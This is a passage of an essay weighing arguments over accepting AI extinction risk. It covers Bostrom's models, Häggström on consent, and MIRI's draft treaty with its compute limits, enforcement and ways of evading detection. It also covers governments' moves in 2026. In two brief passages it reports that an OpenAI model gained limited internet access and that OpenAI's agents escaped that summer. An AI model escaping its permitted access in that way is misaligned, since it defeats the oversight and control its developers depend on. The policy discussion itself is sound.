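In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another answer in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about both people alive today and the distant future, and see no fundamental tension between the two. If the risk is as high as they believe, they are right, because waiting is better for both. If the risk is 10%, the interests of people who would die during a halt conflict with those of people who might never be born without one.

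Existing people can care about later generations without giving them equal weight. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, Bostrom's basic formula, without discounting, recommends launching after about nine years. The risk is then still 32%, and people alive today can expect 774 more years on average. If they made the fairly small sacrifice of a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

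### Risking everything for growth

Superintelligence might also make people rich. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how much risk of extinction from AI people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the version that Stanford GSB describes, the risk is 1% a year, and people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. These people would accept the risk for about 40 years, by which time consumption would have grown 50-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction would be about a third (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

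According to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), the best choice is never to run the AI if the annual risk doubles. More cautious people would accept slower growth in return for less danger. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the options of pausing for safety work and of growing without advanced AI, and finds that they weaken the case for accepting high risks. Wealth alone therefore does not come close to justifying the risks MIRI believes in. The case for accepting a 90% risk depends on AI making lives very long, and Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality.

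Jones worries that the entrepreneurs who design these systems may tolerate more risk than the average person. His model estimates how much risk a person with given preferences should accept, but it doesn't address whether someone else may accept that risk for them.

### Who may take the risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest family members as a bridge ahead begins to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and a sane passenger declines. Häggström adds that this driver at least asked, whereas the head of an AI company has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

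Saving five minutes is trivial compared with curing ageing, so the taxi example is little help in judging how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. It better illustrates the duty to ask people before putting them at risk. Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out this duty, because a surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed and endangers nobody else. Launching superintelligence would endanger everyone in the world, including healthy people and those who had refused.

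Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and that it counts people's years of life and wellbeing but hardly any of their other preferences, such as wanting humanity to continue. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because an old person may want a delay for a grandchild's sake while a young person may want to hurry for a grandparent's. His argument leaves out people who care about generations not yet born.

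Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He does not think everybody should have a veto, since that would forbid nearly every large project. A halt also raises a problem of consent, because nobody has asked the dying, whom AI might save, whether they agree to it. But withholding a possible rescue from people is usually a lesser wrong than exposing them to a new danger, and most legal systems treat it that way.

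Sick people might not vote to gamble either. Bostrom argues that old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. To show that old people value living longer, he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People this reluctant to give up time might also refuse a large chance of immediate death, although they would stand to gain far more in this case.

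A reader of Bostrom's paper found a more disturbing implication in a footnote, where Bostrom lets *x* stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

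Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equal, and that the second deal leaves people's fates extremely unequal. The point about inequality is fair. The moral distinction is weaker for a company that launches a product knowing it has a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the company is doing more than allowing progress.

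### Long odds and acceptable odds

The case against the gamble differs from Pascal's wager, though people sometimes dismiss arguments about extinction as a version of it. Blaise Pascal claimed that even a slim chance of eternal bliss makes it worth believing in God. Few people in this dispute put the risk of extinction much below 1%, and people sensibly act on 1% chances all the time. The loss is also finite, and it is terrible enough if one counts only the people now alive. Häggström is warier of acting on much smaller probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, but he is not prepared to forbid a technology because of that calculation alone.

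The case for gambling can be much closer to Pascal's wager. Bostrom calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might do far more than stop ageing. If success gave people a million years instead, the break-even risk would be 99.996%. Even at Yudkowsky's 99.5% risk, launching would be worth 5,000 expected years, against 40 for never launching. With a large enough prize, launching comes out ahead even when extinction is almost certain, which is a good reason not to decide by expected years alone. It also means that Yudkowsky and Soares need more than a high probability of catastrophe to win the argument. They must also show that people can wait, or object on moral grounds to staking everyone's life.

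Yudkowsky has been willing to accept some risk. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it could carry out a task big enough to stop others from building one that kills everyone. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting any real chance of survivors, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He also thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

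The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Yudkowsky's figure of 50% is much higher, but it reflected his view in 2022 that companies could not simply decide to stop and that the alternative was almost certain extinction. He did not mean that curing disease would justify such a risk. If governments can enforce a halt, as he now hopes, there is a better alternative, and by the same reasoning he would accept far less risk.

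## The shutdown they propose instead, and its own risks

Rejecting the gamble makes sense only if a halt would be better, and a halt is dangerous too. Countries might go to war over it, or keep it in place long after it was no longer needed. In 2023 Yudkowsky described the halt he wanted, and MIRI's researchers have since written a draft treaty detailed enough to criticise article by article.

### What Yudkowsky asked for

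In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as training algorithms became more efficient. If he could write the laws freely, he might allow one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Such a system could not be trained on internet text, or to the point where it started talking or planning. He would drop this exception if it complicated matters.

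Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement caused an uproar. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

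Some critics accused him of calling for violence, or for nuclear strikes on data centres. Two days later he explained that he meant conventional weapons, and that the nuclear risk would come from the other country's retaliation. He returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argues that people can foresee and avoid lawful force, whereas attacks by individuals frighten everyone and would not stop AI, because other companies would keep buying the same chips.

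Yudkowsky did not propose nuclear strikes, contrary to his critics' claims, but his proposal is still extraordinary. As he concedes, most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and his alliance would bomb even a country that had never agreed to the rules.

### A draft treaty

Members of Congress have asked Yudkowsky and Soares for concrete proposals, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the book's online supplement. They replied that they were not policy experts, but offered a preliminary draft by MIRI's technical governance team that might contain "some foolish mistakes". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a version with fifteen articles, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join later.

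The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are low. About thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running existing models, but nobody could train a new one with even a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

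Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that costs about $30,000. Sixteen of them, running perfectly without a break, would take this long to reach the forbidden level:

*10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years*

A small hidden cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so it could do a modest training run unmonitored but could not quickly train a large model.

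Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and training spread across many sites. The TIME essay included no such restrictions. But they are more lenient than Yudkowsky was about existing chips, and they explicitly allow narrow AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

If a country violated the treaty, other states would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they turned to sabotage or bombing. An attacker would have to announce its target and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. A country could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large AI clusters, and other states could still attack it if it tried to build ASI.

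The voting rules would let either the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Such inspections need the unanimous agreement of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be those two countries. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely on their own intelligence services as well, but a government that suspected its rival and could not send inspectors would be under pressure to act on intelligence reports alone.

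### Why not build it together, and what the time is for

Some people who fear a race would prefer a single international project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that such a project would do more than an American government project to limit any one country's power, and would have more legitimacy. It might also have a bigger lead over its competitors, which would reduce the pressure to rush.

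Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that nobody has the technical ability to build AI safely. They compare such a project to an international team of alchemists, which could no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist could. They also doubt that the head of the project could refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades while scientists kept promising a cure for cancer. They cite the operators at Chernobyl, who went ahead with their fatal test after abandoning it three times, and NASA, which launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. In both cases, they argue, stopping a fourth time would have been embarrassing.

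Two disasters are weak evidence that human patience has a limit, and NASA also delayed launching the James Webb Space Telescope for years. Officials running MIRI's halt would also have to keep refusing people for decades, though a flat ban is easier to defend than separate judgements on each proposal. Scher and colleagues at MIRI might eventually accept a joint project. Their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a cautious, globally monitored project, a consensus that alignment methods work for ASI, and a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years.

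Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced humans will do much of that research. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they imagine people a step or two beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who could tell a real solution from one that only sounds right. Such people would have ordinary human emotions, so nobody would have to give them human values from scratch. Biotechnology researchers have told Yudkowsky and Soares that there are promising ways to do this soon, but the two writers consider it very uncertain whether the plan would work. They also think it reasonable to worry that enhanced people might seize power, and would start with visibly altruistic people and enhance them slowly.

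Geniuses have not always had good judgment. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, which the book itself uses as an example of experts fooling themselves, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Supporters of a halt don't have to accept this particular plan, but they need some plan to work eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that it can't, because better algorithms or a rogue actor would probably defeat any ban in the end.

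### War over a data centre

A war over enforcement would itself be a catastrophe. Suppose that bombing a data centre has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and that the data centre, if left alone, has a 20% chance of producing a superintelligence. The strike would then kill 5% of humanity on average. If a superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, leaving the data centre alone would kill 19% on average, so the strike is better. If that chance is only 10%, leaving the data centre alone would kill 2% on average, so the strike is worse. The two options are equal if the chance is 25%.

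These figures are only an illustration, but they show that the objection is strongest when the target has nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war were 1%, striking would lead to fewer expected deaths than not striking, even at a 10% risk from AI. Extinction would also prevent all later generations, which a nuclear war probably would not. But governments can be wrong about what they are bombing. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons Iraq did not have, and a strike on a harmless data centre would risk a war without reducing the danger from AI.

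Yudkowsky expects clear threats to make most strikes unnecessary. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he imagines North Korea, which has around fifty nuclear bombs, building a data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China would tell North Korea that they were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, which would be suicidal. He cites Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and Scher and colleagues add the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these precedents are weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed country would respond.

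### Cheating and better algorithms

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that no government that understood the danger would want to cheat on a ban, because it would be killing itself. They admit that some state might be reckless enough to cheat if its leaders expected a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. Many specialists' estimates of the danger are closer to that 5% than to MIRI's figure. A treaty would therefore have to deter governments that are worried but not certain, and whether it did would depend on their chance of getting caught.

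That chance is fairly good at present. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that satellites can find large data centres, which use as much electricity as a small city. A state could hide one inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but powering 200,000 chips would take about twenty tanker trucks of fuel every day. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the key machines for the most advanced chips, and a country would probably need more than a decade to replace the whole supply chain.

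Better algorithms would gradually undo these advantages. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so a cluster of 16 equals roughly 50 to 160 home computers. At that rate, a single home computer could do what the cluster can do now in about four years, and inspectors would have to monitor people's homes.

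For this reason MIRI's team would restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed progress to a tenth of its present pace, the same change would take about forty years, longer than the three decades Yudkowsky thinks safety work might take. But one good idea could shorten that time considerably. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to detect.

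The nuclear record is also only partly reassuring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it would not survive even one failure of the treaty they propose.

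### Who would hold the power, and for how long

Restricting research would require monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Under the draft, inspectors could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, monitor where they worked next, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A footnote raises the possibility of treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

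The book's online supplement says that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. Yudkowsky adds that the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny, and that very few people want to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument holds only if somebody can align one, which MIRI thinks present methods almost certainly can't do. It should appeal most to people who are hopeful about alignment but afraid of dictators.

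Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This could happen if the treaty collapsed while the chips were still in place, because a country could begin a huge training run almost at once. AI might then improve in one large jump, without the gradual steps that give people time to notice problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI and governments are more likely to accept the treaty.

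A halt could also succeed and never end. Either the United States or China could veto any loosening of the rules. The draft suggests that leaders might also want to solve unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the ban, and no society has fully solved either. For somebody who puts the risk from AI at 10% and counts only people alive now, even a twenty-year wait does more harm than good, so the possibility of an endless one is a strong reason to refuse the treaty.

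### How close governments came in 2026

OpenAI has briefly paused some of its own work. It announced a two-week pause of some training in August, Axios reported, and from 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That technology is useful for a shutdown, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and no other company had to join.

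On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Hiring auditors does not limit what a company can train, though the auditors may find problems.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The United States and China, whose agreement MIRI considers essential, did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He was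 asking governments to manage the risks of AI, which they could do without halting its development.

An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, may matter more to MIRI's strategy. It warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. MIRI's plan depends on leaders coming to fear superintelligence, and the essay is some evidence that Chinese officials can discuss that fear openly, though it falls far short of an offer to stop AI development.

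The calls closest to MIRI's have come from outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, and strong public support. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

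MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its treaty in one step, so it suggests that the United States and China start by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each would also track its own chips and research and share some information. None of these events of 2026 led to even those first steps. MIRI replies, correctly, that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, but the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer was not enough.

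Delay also makes the draft less adequate. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to act before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported. But in an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. If existing models can already contribute that much to AI research, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how companies train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections than the draft provides for.
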